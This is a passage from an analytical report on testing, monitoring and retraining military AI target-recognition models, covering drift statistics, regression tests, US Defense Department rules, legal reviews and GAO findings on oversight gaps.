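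Software compares new inputs with the training data, and analysts establish the right answer for a sample of cases. If either check reveals a problem, deciding what to do is easier if the army has already set retest triggers, which are changes that oblige it to test again. A trigger might be a new camera or a fall in recall below 85 per cent. Without triggers, a busy command can keep putting off the retest. Until the retest is over, the command can change the threshold, use the model only where it still works, or switch it off.

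If the model needs retraining, developers add labelled cases from the new conditions to the training data and train it again. Testers examine the new version, and the army either releases it or keeps the earlier one. The army may also have to return to the earlier version after a release, which engineers call a rollback. A rollback is quick only if the army has kept the old weights, the old threshold and the software that prepares the pictures. It removes only the faults that the update introduced, so a detector that failed in snow before the update will fail in snow again.

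In 2023 the National Academies judged the US Air Force unprepared for a cycle of retraining and retesting. Many commercial tools for this work are designed for a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which units near the front often lack. Those units may have to retrain and test models on the spot and send their updates to a central system later. Until then, two units could be using different versions of the same detector, and a test of one version would not cover the other.

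### Monitoring inputs without labels

An input monitor checks whether the data reaching the model still resembles the data it learned from. It needs no labels, so it can work within minutes. One simple method sorts the photographs into groups, such as dark, medium and bright, and compares the size of each group then and now. If *p*₁ is the first group's share of the training photographs, *q*₁ is its share of this week's, and so on for the other groups, then

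distance = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + |*p*₃ − *q*₃| + …)

The distance is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no group in common. Here is an invented example:

| Brightness | Share of training photographs | Share of this week's photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Bright | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

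The differences add up to 60 points, so the distance is 0.3. This means 30 per cent of this week's photographs would have to move to another group for the two mixes to match. Even if nothing had changed, chance alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.02 in a random sample of 1,000 photographs and about 0.08 in a sample of 50, so the alarm level has to depend on the sample size.

The same formula works for the size of objects, the type of ground or the model's own scores. Other measures cover several conditions together. One that the Department of Defense mentions, set difference combinatorial coverage, counts the combinations, such as forest with radar, that occur in one dataset but not in the other. The department says these measures are still being researched and that good ways to compare a dataset with the conditions expected in the field are generally lacking, which leaves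 much to expert judgement.

A large distance doesn't always mean that the model performs worse. The bright photographs in the table might come from a new camera setting that doesn't affect the detector's performance. If the monitor raises false alarms like this every week, its users will stop investigating them.

A small distance does not prove that the system is safe either. Suppose that one photograph in a hundred shows an enemy vehicle, and that the enemy welds a cage onto every vehicle. Only 1 per cent of the photographs have changed, so the distance can rise by at most 0.01, which is less than chance usually produces in a sample of 1,000. Yet the detector might now miss every vehicle. The monitor would also miss the enemy's switch to white pick-up trucks in the earlier example if the trucks looked the same and were as common as before.

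Testers can learn a little more without labels by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. In metamorphic testing, they alter an input in a way that should not change the answer. If turning a photograph by five degrees lowers the model's score for "tank" from 0.9 to 0.3, the model is unreliable on that kind of picture, whether or not the picture shows a tank. In differential testing, they run two models on the same pictures and examine the cases where they disagree. These methods miss mistakes that a model makes consistently or that both models share.

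### Confirmed outcomes

An accuracy monitor compares the model's answers with what was really there. This measures what a commander wants to know, but somebody has to confirm what was there first. In war, confirmation can take weeks, and for many targets it never happens. If it takes three weeks and the detector proposes 50 targets a day, the army will have received 1,050 proposals from a failing model before the first evidence arrives.

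A strike may destroy the object that would have shown whether the detector was right. The confirmed cases can also be a poor sample of the rest. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 enemy vehicles on open ground and 50 of 100 in woodland, so its true recall is 70 per cent. If drones later confirm 80 per cent of the vehicles on open ground but only 10 per cent of those under trees, the detector will have found 77 of the 90 confirmed vehicles, and its measured recall will be 86 per cent.

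Missed targets are the hardest errors to count. If analysts check only the photographs that the detector flagged, every vehicle they confirm will be one that it found, so recall will appear to be 100 per cent. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) describes a partial remedy from the early days of Project Maven. An analyst who saw the software mistake a palm tree for a person could press a button labelled "train AI", and the system saved the frames before and after that moment for relabelling. The button made it easy to collect mistakes that analysts noticed, but not cases where both the analyst and the software had overlooked a person.

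To estimate recall, analysts must also examine photographs that the detector did not flag. Suppose it flags 2,000 of 100,000 photographs, and 900 of those show a vehicle. The analysts check all 1,000 photographs that scored just below the threshold and find 60 vehicles. They then check a random 970 of the remaining 97,000 and find one. They checked one in a hundred of these, so that vehicle represents about 100. The detector therefore missed about 160 in total, and its estimated recall is 900 out of 1,060, or 85 per cent.

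The estimate depends heavily on that single photograph. It would have been 94 per cent if the random check had found no vehicles, and 78 per cent if it had found two. Getting a steadier estimate would require checking thousands more photographs, nearly all of which would show no vehicle.

An army can also create cases with known answers, for example by parking captured vehicles where its own drones will fly over them. This provides labels that are certain and available quickly, but it cannot show how well the detector handles camouflage the enemy has just invented.

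### When is a bad week a real change?

Suppose the detector's recall was 90 per cent when the army accepted it, and this week it found 81 of 100 confirmed targets. If its recall were still 90 per cent, the chance of finding 81 or fewer would be

sum over *k* from 0 to 81 of C(100, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(100 − *k*) ≈ 0.0046

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* targets out of 100. So a week this bad would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, or about once in 220 weeks.

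The calculation assumes that the 100 results are independent and that the 90 per cent figure is exact. Results from a few flights over the same column of vehicles would be much weaker evidence. If the 90 per cent came from a test on only 100 targets, luck alone would produce a drop this large about 4 per cent of the time.

Repeating the check also makes it more likely that at least one result will be misleading by chance. The table shows what happens if the army checks 100 confirmed targets every week for a year.

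| Alarm if the detector finds at most | False alarm in a given week | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm in a given week if recall has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 targets | 4.0% | 88% | 87% |
| 81 targets | 0.46% | 21% | 64% |
| 79 targets | 0.08% | 4% | 44% |

An alarm threshold that looks strict for a single week gives a model that is working properly a 21 per cent chance of a false alarm over a year. An army that monitors 20 such models would expect about five false alarms a year. To keep the yearly chance below 5 per cent for each model, the army must set the threshold at 79 or lower, and this week's 81 would not trigger an alarm.

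The stricter level makes the monitor slower. If recall has fallen to 80 per cent, the army will need a little more than two weeks on average to notice, with a 10 per cent chance of needing more than four. It can save time by treating 81 as a warning and looking more closely. If the detector finds 81 of another 100 targets the following week, the chance of such a poor result over the two weeks together would be less than 1 in 10,000 if recall had not changed, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

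The right level depends on the consequences of each mistake. If an alarm means only that two analysts spend an afternoon looking at photographs, 84 may be sensible. If it takes a system that protects soldiers from drones out of service, the army will want more evidence first, but a failing model will then stay in use for longer.

### What a retrained model must pass

Retraining changes weights throughout the model, so it can alter answers unrelated to the reason for the update. The risk is greatest if developers train only on the new pictures, because the loss then doesn't penalise mistakes on the old ones. The model may improve in snow but get worse in the desert. Developers usually mix old pictures with the new ones to limit this.

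Testers begin by repeating the earlier tests, which engineers call regression testing. They need a result for each class of object, because an average can hide a serious drop in accuracy on one class. This hypothetical test uses 1,000 photographs, and an answer counts as correct when the model names the right class.

| Class | Photographs | Correct, old model | Correct, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
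| Armoured vehicles | 400 | 340 (85%) | 372 (93%) |
| Military lorries | 500 | 400 (80%) | 460 (92%) |
| Marked ambulances | 100 | 95 (95%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 835 (83.5%) | 902 (90.2%) |

Accuracy rises by almost seven points, but the number of misidentified ambulances goes from five to 30. Testers who released every version with a higher average accuracy would release this one. With only ten ambulances in the test, the new model might have made just two or three extra mistakes, which testers could have put down to chance, so the test needs enough photographs of each rare class. Testers should also choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.5 from the new model may not mean the same thing as a 0.5 from the old one.

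Developers then need to test the model under the conditions that prompted the update, on cases they have not used for training. Ukraine's Avengers team, which develops recognition models within the defence ministry, keeps a separate set of cases for these tests. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a test for a particular Russian tank includes pictures of it in other colours, under camouflage, behind bushes and beneath an anti-drone net.

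Attack tests also have to be repeated, since an adversarial patch that failed against the old model may work against the new one, and the enemy may have influenced the new training data. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, Smith (2023) divides an assessment into attacks on the model, ordinary cyber security, and performance. He also wants assessors to document what they did not evaluate, which matters more in a hurried retest.

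The last step is a trial with users, because an analyst who has learned that the old detector confuses greenhouses with launchers will not be ready for the new one's mistakes. The Pentagon's operational test office wants a test under realistic conditions before any substantive update to a system that can lead to lethal effects. The National Academies agree, and suggest that this "mini-OT" (a small operational test) could be run in a simulation. A simulation is quicker but can only cover conditions that its makers already understand.

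The National Academies expect the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the change, with later versions usually needing less. That is reasonable for a change to the screen layout but riskier for retraining, because a few hundred new pictures can affect thousands of answers, and nobody knows the real scope of the change until the regression tests are finished.

An army can reduce the remaining risk by running the new version alongside the old one for a few days without acting on the new version's answers, and then giving it to one unit first. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, has added a formal accreditation step for models that analyse imagery. MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in Year of AI, Whitworth says* reported that the agency had set evaluation criteria and a standard model card, and had accredited two models, one of them from Maven.

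### Frozen models and models that learn in use

The army does not need to do some of the work of detecting changed conditions and retesting if it never changes the model, but constant changes to the model would make some of that work impossible.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main risk | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Every copy behaves as it did in the test | Loses accuracy as conditions change | The version in use, in the conditions tested |
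| Periodic retraining | Adapts to new conditions | Each update can bring new mistakes | Each released version |
| Learning in use | Adapts fastest | Copies diverge, and the enemy can steer what they learn | A version that no longer exists |

A frozen model suits a task in which little changes, such as recognising a force's own aircraft. It also gives users time to learn its faults. But its accuracy can still change, so it needs monitoring as much as the others do.

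The Department of Defense expects systems to be retrained continuously and to keep learning, and concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". Evaluators would then have to judge versions that nobody has tested. The department's later guidebook on autonomous systems lists this kind of learning as a separate challenge and extends testing into operations.

Letting a system keep learning while in use is easiest to defend when its mistakes do little harm and the right answer soon becomes known. Neither condition holds for a system that proposes targets. A compromise is to let the system adjust only one or two quantities, such as its estimate of the base rate, within limits that testers have already examined. Any other change should wait for the next tested version.

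### How fast have armies updated their models?

In May 2018, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then deputy chief of Project Maven, said staff had retrained the project's first algorithm six times in five days after sending it to US Africa Command. They relabelled the data, retrained the model and returned it to the field in about a day, sometimes less. Some of the labellers were recruits waiting for their security clearances. Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s Project Maven AI program already deploying capabilities* describes a slower schedule for wider releases, with one set of algorithms in December and another in March and April.

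Floyd's figures measure how often the team changed the model, not how much it improved. Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia, in Africa Command's area, found Maven's early software useless. Floyd also did not describe the tests that each of the six versions passed. A day is enough time to rerun stored tests automatically, but hardly enough for new attack tests and a trial with users.

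Ukraine's Zvook network is the clearest documented example of updating a model for a new threat. It listens for drones and missiles with microphones that cost about $500 a station. The developers told CSIS that when Russia introduces a new type of drone, they need about a week to record enough of its sound to train the model. They then update all the stations remotely.

Systems that detect attack drones by sound are relatively easy to retest. A drone's engine sounds much the same over every village, and the drone usually explodes or is shot down within the hour, which provides a quick and reliable label. Testers may never get that confirmation for a launcher hidden under a net.

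Cameras have been harder. In 2022 the Avengers team trained models on footage of passing Russian columns from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russia withdrew from the north, the columns stopped and the models became much less useful. Retraining on more road footage would not have helped, so the team had to move to drone footage, which had new angles, resolutions and object sizes. It also began to build many small models for particular sensors instead of one large one. Small models are quicker to retrain, but each needs its own tests.

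CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers now retrain recognition models frequently to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it does not give a specific interval, such as Zvook's one week. The supply of data has since grown. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* describes a platform with constantly updated datasets. *Development of interceptor drones*, a Ukrainian news report from 2026, says that more than 100 companies train and validate models in another secure data room, using images of aerial targets taken by different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day.

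*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Avengers platform held more than five million labelled frames by September 2026. The ministry delays releasing the data to protect soldiers who are still fighting, so outside developers are always training on data from a slightly earlier stage of the war.

### Can retesting keep up?

If an enemy changes its methods at regular intervals, and an army needs less than one interval to respond, then

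share of time the model is up to date = 1 − (time to respond ÷ time between changes)

Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every six weeks. The army takes two weeks to notice, one week to collect and label pictures, one day to retrain the model and one week to test it. The updated model is ready after 29 days, so it is current for the remaining 13 days of the 42, or 31 per cent of the time. Faster computers would hardly help, because training takes a single day. Noticing the change a week earlier would raise the share to 48 per cent.

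Formal approval can take far longer than any of these steps. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency invites companies to a 90-day process to validate their image-recognition models. If every retrained version had to repeat this process, the enemy in the example would have changed its camouflage twice more before the army could release the update. It makes sense to use a process of that length for a new model or supplier and a shorter one for updates.

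Skipping the tests would be even faster, and a commander whose troops are dying because a detector misses new drones has a strong argument for skipping them. An untested update may be better than a model known to have failed, but it may also be worse in ways that go unnoticed for weeks, because the outcomes that would reveal the damage arrive slowly.

Much of the retest can be quick, because an army with evaluation as fast as Maven's can run its stored tests on every version. Confirmed cases from the new conditions are scarcer. If a week of fighting yields 300 independent cases and the model gets them all right, the army can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. That may be enough to justify using the update to flag photographs for an analyst, but the army would need more evidence before using it in a weapon that selects its own targets.

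## When do the rules require a new test, and are they followed?

Two documents from the US Department of Defense contain some of the most detailed public rules on retesting military AI. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that find or attack targets partly or wholly by themselves. Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, whether or not they are weapons. Both require a system's owner to watch for changes and retest when a change matters. Neither sets a numerical threshold, such as a five-percentage-point fall in recall, at which the owner must act.

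### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous, even if an operator can call it off. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank them first. The operator has to choose a particular target or group, such as one formation of tanks, and not just a type of target, such as tanks in general.

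The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most for target recognition. A program that proposes targets on a screen at headquarters is not obviously a weapon, even if a missile strikes one of those targets an hour later. The directive does apply to the same recognition model if developers put it in the missile's seeker, so two copies of one model can come under different rules.

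### Which changes require a new test or a new review?

For weapons within its scope, the directive requires realistic tests before fielding, including tests against an enemy who adapts. After the first operational test, any change to the system must go through "appropriate" testing to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. Retraining a model changes the system, so it is covered. The clause leaves a lot to judgement, though. A programme could argue that no safety feature has become worse if a retrained model finds fewer tanks in snow, but it could hardly argue that if the model starts to flag ambulances.

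The directive also requires extra tests for each new "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. This works well for conventional software, in which a new function often adds a new state. But retraining a model may change which objects make the weapon move from tracking to attacking without adding a state, and testers who looked only for new states would miss that change.

The weapon's owner also has to monitor the design and the environment for changes that call for more testing. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that monitoring is in place for changes in its surroundings, input data and use, and that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

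Senior approval is a separate requirement. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside the scope of their approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially".

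The table applies these clauses to an autonomous weapon that already has senior approval.

| Change | New tests | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model on more pictures of the approved targets | Yes, as appropriate | Only if the algorithm now differs substantially |
| Developers add a new type of target | Yes | Yes, if the type is outside the approved set |
| Developers adapt a desert weapon for the Arctic | Yes | Yes, if the approval did not cover the Arctic |
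| A commander wants to use the unmodified desert weapon in the Arctic | Yes, if monitoring shows a need | Unclear, but commanders must keep to the uses for which the weapon has been tested and approved |
| The enemy adopts decoys that nobody expected | Yes, if monitoring shows a need | Unclear, as long as nobody modifies the weapon |

The last two rows are unclear because the clause on repeated review applies to modified versions. A model can lose half its recall without anyone modifying it, as the vehicle detector did in the winter campaign. In such cases the main protection is the monitoring clause, which works only if someone is measuring recall.

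### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

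The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, such as incoming missiles and drones, not people. A programme that relies on any of the four exemptions should record its reasons before development and again before fielding.

These weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, retesting and monitoring. A gun that shoots down drones over a base may not need an under secretary's signature, but its owner must still test its model after retraining. The same is true of a semi-autonomous missile whose recognition software suggests targets to a pilot.

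In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers only that review and its requirements and does not mention the separate section on testing, so on a plain reading the duty to test and monitor remains even when the review is waived. That reading may no longer hold under the department's later policies, some of which let other officials waive requirements.

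### What Manual 5000.101 adds

The manual assigns particular people tasks that carry out the general duty to monitor. The program manager must write a plan for the years after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger a new operational test. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and name the performance measures that testers will recheck as sensors, data and threats change. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the model, whether they retrain it during the test, and which regression tests follow.

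Testers must make it possible to detect drift in time and must support ways of raising an alert, switching a system off or returning to an earlier version. The manual also requires tests for attacks on the model, including data poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means questioning a system to get information out of it. These tasks correspond to problems described in earlier sections, so a programme that did all of them properly would have a serious retesting system.

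The main weakness is that the program manager chooses what triggers a retest. For the vehicle detector, one manager might order a retest when recall falls below 85 per cent, and another when it falls below 50. Both would have stated their criteria, as the manual requires. The manager is also responsible for delivering the system on time, and a strict trigger makes that harder. Testers and senior officials can object when they review the strategy, but the manual sets no minimum that they could insist on.

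The Pentagon's operational test office approves exceptions to the manual for the programmes it oversees. The manual also covers systems other than weapons, so it can apply to software that proposes targets but falls outside the directive, provided the department acquires it through the usual channels. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which it describes as the most mature area for these tests. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but the department intends to add both once test methods mature.

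### Are these texts still current?

By late 2026, no replacement for either document had been publicly announced, and debate still centred on the existing terms. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for an update because people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence, because the department does not publish every change. In April 2026, for example, it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, says the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas people start the action now. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical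 guidelines but does not supply them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements are compatible with the chapter, which describes future systems. If the department builds those systems, many could move from the semi-autonomous group, which needs no senior review, to the autonomous group, which usually does.

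### The British directive and the Political Declaration

The UK's main policy is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it would cover a British program that only proposes targets to staff. It applies throughout a system's life, including its time in service. The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021 to advise on and challenge its policies, according to *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI. The panel can criticise a programme, but the ministry and the armed forces decide whether to field a system.

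The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a 2023 US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning or receive constant updates, states should make sure, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. The wording is close to that of Directive 3000.09 and has the same gap, because a model can lose accuracy without losing a safety feature.

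The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. A tester or an ally can still cite it as a public promise when a government proposes to skip a retest. The declaration cannot show whether any state that endorsed it has retested anything.

### Does retraining create a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt one. The article does not mention software updates, which leaves open whether a retrained model counts as new.

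A reviewer could argue that retraining a missile's software does not require a new legal review, because the missile, its warhead and its purpose are the same. Armies update software constantly, and a full legal review of every update would make quick retraining impossible. Retraining Ukraine's Zvook network to recognize the sound of a new drone took about a week, and a review lasting months would have made the update useless.

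The opposite answer, that retraining requires a new review, is based on the review's purpose. A central legal question about any weapon is whether its users can direct it at a military target and avoid civilians. For an ordinary missile, the answer depends largely on its guidance and warhead. For a weapon that recognises its own targets, it also depends on the model's weights. The retrained detector in the previous section misidentified 30 of 100 ambulances, up from five before retraining, so a lawyer who had approved the earlier version would have relied on an error rate that no longer applied.

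Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (2006) supports a middle position, under which a weapon needs review if a modification alters its function or was made after the weapon passed an earlier review. The guidance does not bind states, and it was not written with monthly changes to a neural network in mind. Whether a change in error rates alters a weapon's function is still a matter of opinion.

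A workable rule would tie the legal review to stated limits. The lawyer would approve the weapon for certain targets and places, and only while it flags, for example, fewer than 1 in 100 ambulances in an agreed test. Each retrained version would need the regression test, but would go back to the lawyer only if it broke a limit. By the 3/*n* rule from the section on testing, each version would have to get through about 300 independent photographs of ambulances without a mistake to show that it met this limit, which is demanding but possible.

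The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a similar legal review of the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. "Modification" is broad enough to include retraining, although the directive does not define how large a modification must be to require a review. Few states publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot count how many retrained models have been reviewed.

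### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. One is that risk assessment should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons that use new technology. The principles are not binding, and none of them specifies when a state must repeat a test.

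The group's current mandate is to work out elements of a possible agreement, which could be a treaty or something weaker, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks in New York. The vote shows wide support for action, but a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies that field most of these weapons.

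Even agreed elements would not by themselves create a duty to retest. States would first have to negotiate and ratify an agreement, then carry it out at home. The details would again depend on documents like the American manual.

### What GAO found in October 2026

The main evidence on whether US programmes follow the department's guidance is GAO's October 2026 review of ten AI projects. Three of the ten officials answered "don't know" when asked whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment, according to KJZZ. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment.

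The three answers do not prove that anyone broke a rule. Some of the projects were in early stages, and the directive requires senior officials to verify monitoring only before fielding. Some may not be weapons. GAO's review director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Most of the ten teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

GAO did not pick the ten projects at random, and even if it had, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, the answers are worrying because monitoring is hard to add late. Teams have to decide early which pictures and scores a system will store, and an official who doesn't know whether there will be monitoring has probably not yet made sure that the system will store what monitoring needs.

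GAO also reported on the offices that are supposed to help. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A working council on problems shared by several services stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI.

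During that gap, four parts of the department reported problems that more cooperation could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* cites uneven interpretation of the guidance as an example of a problem the council should resolve. This matters for retesting because words such as "appropriate" and "substantially" leave much to each programme's judgement. If nobody compares their decisions, one service may treat a retrained model as a major change while another treats it as routine maintenance.

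GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the vacant posts. The Pentagon agreed to do both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Some of the confusion predates the current leadership. The DoD Inspector General reported in November 2024 that two basic AI policy documents were still drafts that June, which left others in the department unclear about the responsibilities of the Chief Digital and AI Office.

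These findings about staff, plans and intentions give good reason to doubt that the department supervises retesting well, but they do not show how many fielded models have missed a test or whether any of those models failed.

### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

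The cut removed people who approve test plans for major programmes and judge the results independently. It did not directly remove the people who fly the drones and count the errors, because the services run most operational tests themselves. A service that has spent years on a weapon has an interest in a good result, just as a developer does, and the office exists partly to counter that interest.

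The cut also affects oversight after systems are fielded. Under Directive 3000.09, owners collect data after the first operational test "as directed by" this office, which also decides how thoroughly they test each new operating state and sets standards for monitoring and for tests of later changes. The 46 people have to do this as well as oversee tests of ships, aircraft and missiles. The office can do less with half the staff, but the cut alone does not show that any particular AI system went untested.

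### The 2026 push for speed

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. It aims to make the newest commercial AI models available within 30 days of public release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible barriers.

US law generally stops a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its first operational test, and the board cannot waive an act of Congress. But the duty to retest after later changes comes mostly from department policy, including Directive 3000.09 and the manual. The directive's waiver clause does not cover this duty, but the board's waiver power, as written, could. Whether the board has ever waived a retest is not public.

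Thirty days is enough to run thousands of stored test cases and a short trial with users, but hardly enough to collect confirmed outcomes from the field, which can take weeks, or to correct a serious fault and test again. By comparison, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency takes 90 days to validate new image-recognition models. The 30-day target also starts from public release, and testers may not have the model before then unless the supplier provides it early.

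A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September applies the same approach to counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. They must also use test results from other services that face the same threat.

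The memo bars services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to a department announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This rule makes sense for a gun that has not changed, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model. Suppose an update teaches a drone detector to recognise a new attack drone, but the detector also starts to mistake a friendly supply drone for it. Nobody will know about this new risk until someone tests the new version. The rule does no harm if officials treat every retrained model as a new configuration. But if they assume that retraining is immaterial until someone shows otherwise, they may skip the review that would have revealed the risk.

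Reusing another service's results is similarly limited, because a test over a desert range is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in coastal fog, even against identical drones. The services would need to compare the conditions as well as the threat before relying on each other's tests.

The announcement states that the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, and several of its measures depend on prior testing. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a new version on 10 November, so the memo's exact terms may have changed.

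A second September memo could change who does the testing. It creates Project Agincourt, a plan to set up an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office in charge is to try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, while an existing task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority, but it had not become law when the article appeared.

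If testers and users were in the same command, the testers would know how units really use the weapon and could start a retest the day soldiers noticed a problem. But a command that exists to field autonomous weapons would also judge whether they were ready. With a smaller independent test office, fewer outsiders could check the command's judgement.

### The gap left by generative models

The rules fit generative models worst, but Central Command reportedly used one, Claude, to propose targets in the Iran campaign. In June 2026 the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said human judgement would stay "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. The Pentagon did not say in the announcement whether the agents use generative models, although software agents now usually do.

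Directive 3000.09 may not cover a language model that proposes targets to staff, because the model is not a weapon. If officials did count it as part of one, it would probably be semi-autonomous, because a person selects each target, and so would not need senior review. Manual 5000.101 excludes the model because it is generative, so the detailed duties to set retest triggers, detect drift and test for poisoning would not apply to it, although they would apply to a simple vehicle detector on the same screen.

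The law of war still applies to every attack, whatever software the staff used. The department's general test policies also still apply, as do its ethical principles, which call for testing throughout a system's life. Its guidebook on developmental tests also discusses generative AI. A general duty to test therefore remains, and the gap is in the specific procedures.

The department had a practical reason for the exclusion. Testers can compare a detector's answers with labels, but a language model might write a page on why a building is a military target, and there are many good and bad ways to write that page. The model's answer can change with the wording of the request, and may differ even when the same request is repeated. If the supplier replaces the model on its own computers, the army might not know unless the contract requires notice or a fixed version.

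Testers can still check parts of the answer. They can give the model intelligence files whose contents they know and count how many statements in its summary the files support. Small error rates add up quickly in such a text. If a summary contains 20 factual statements, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 180 of every 1,000 summaries would contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, such as a misspelt name, but a wrong coordinate or an outdated description of a building could get people killed. A test therefore has to count serious errors separately.

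The same method can produce retest triggers. An army could keep a few hundred files with known answers and run them again whenever the supplier changes the model, the staff change the standard request, or the system starts to draw on a new database. This would catch many faults in factual summaries. It would work much less well for target rankings, because officers may disagree about the right order, leaving no correct answer to compare the ranking with.

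The 30-day target makes the gap more serious because the commercial models that the department wants to adopt fastest are mostly generative, the kind for which its test procedures are least developed. This hardly matters for a model that drafts routine letters, but for one that ranks targets, the department would need duties like those in the manual before it could claim to control the risk. By late 2026, it had not publicly extended the manual to cover generative models.

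### Is it better to field early or test longer?

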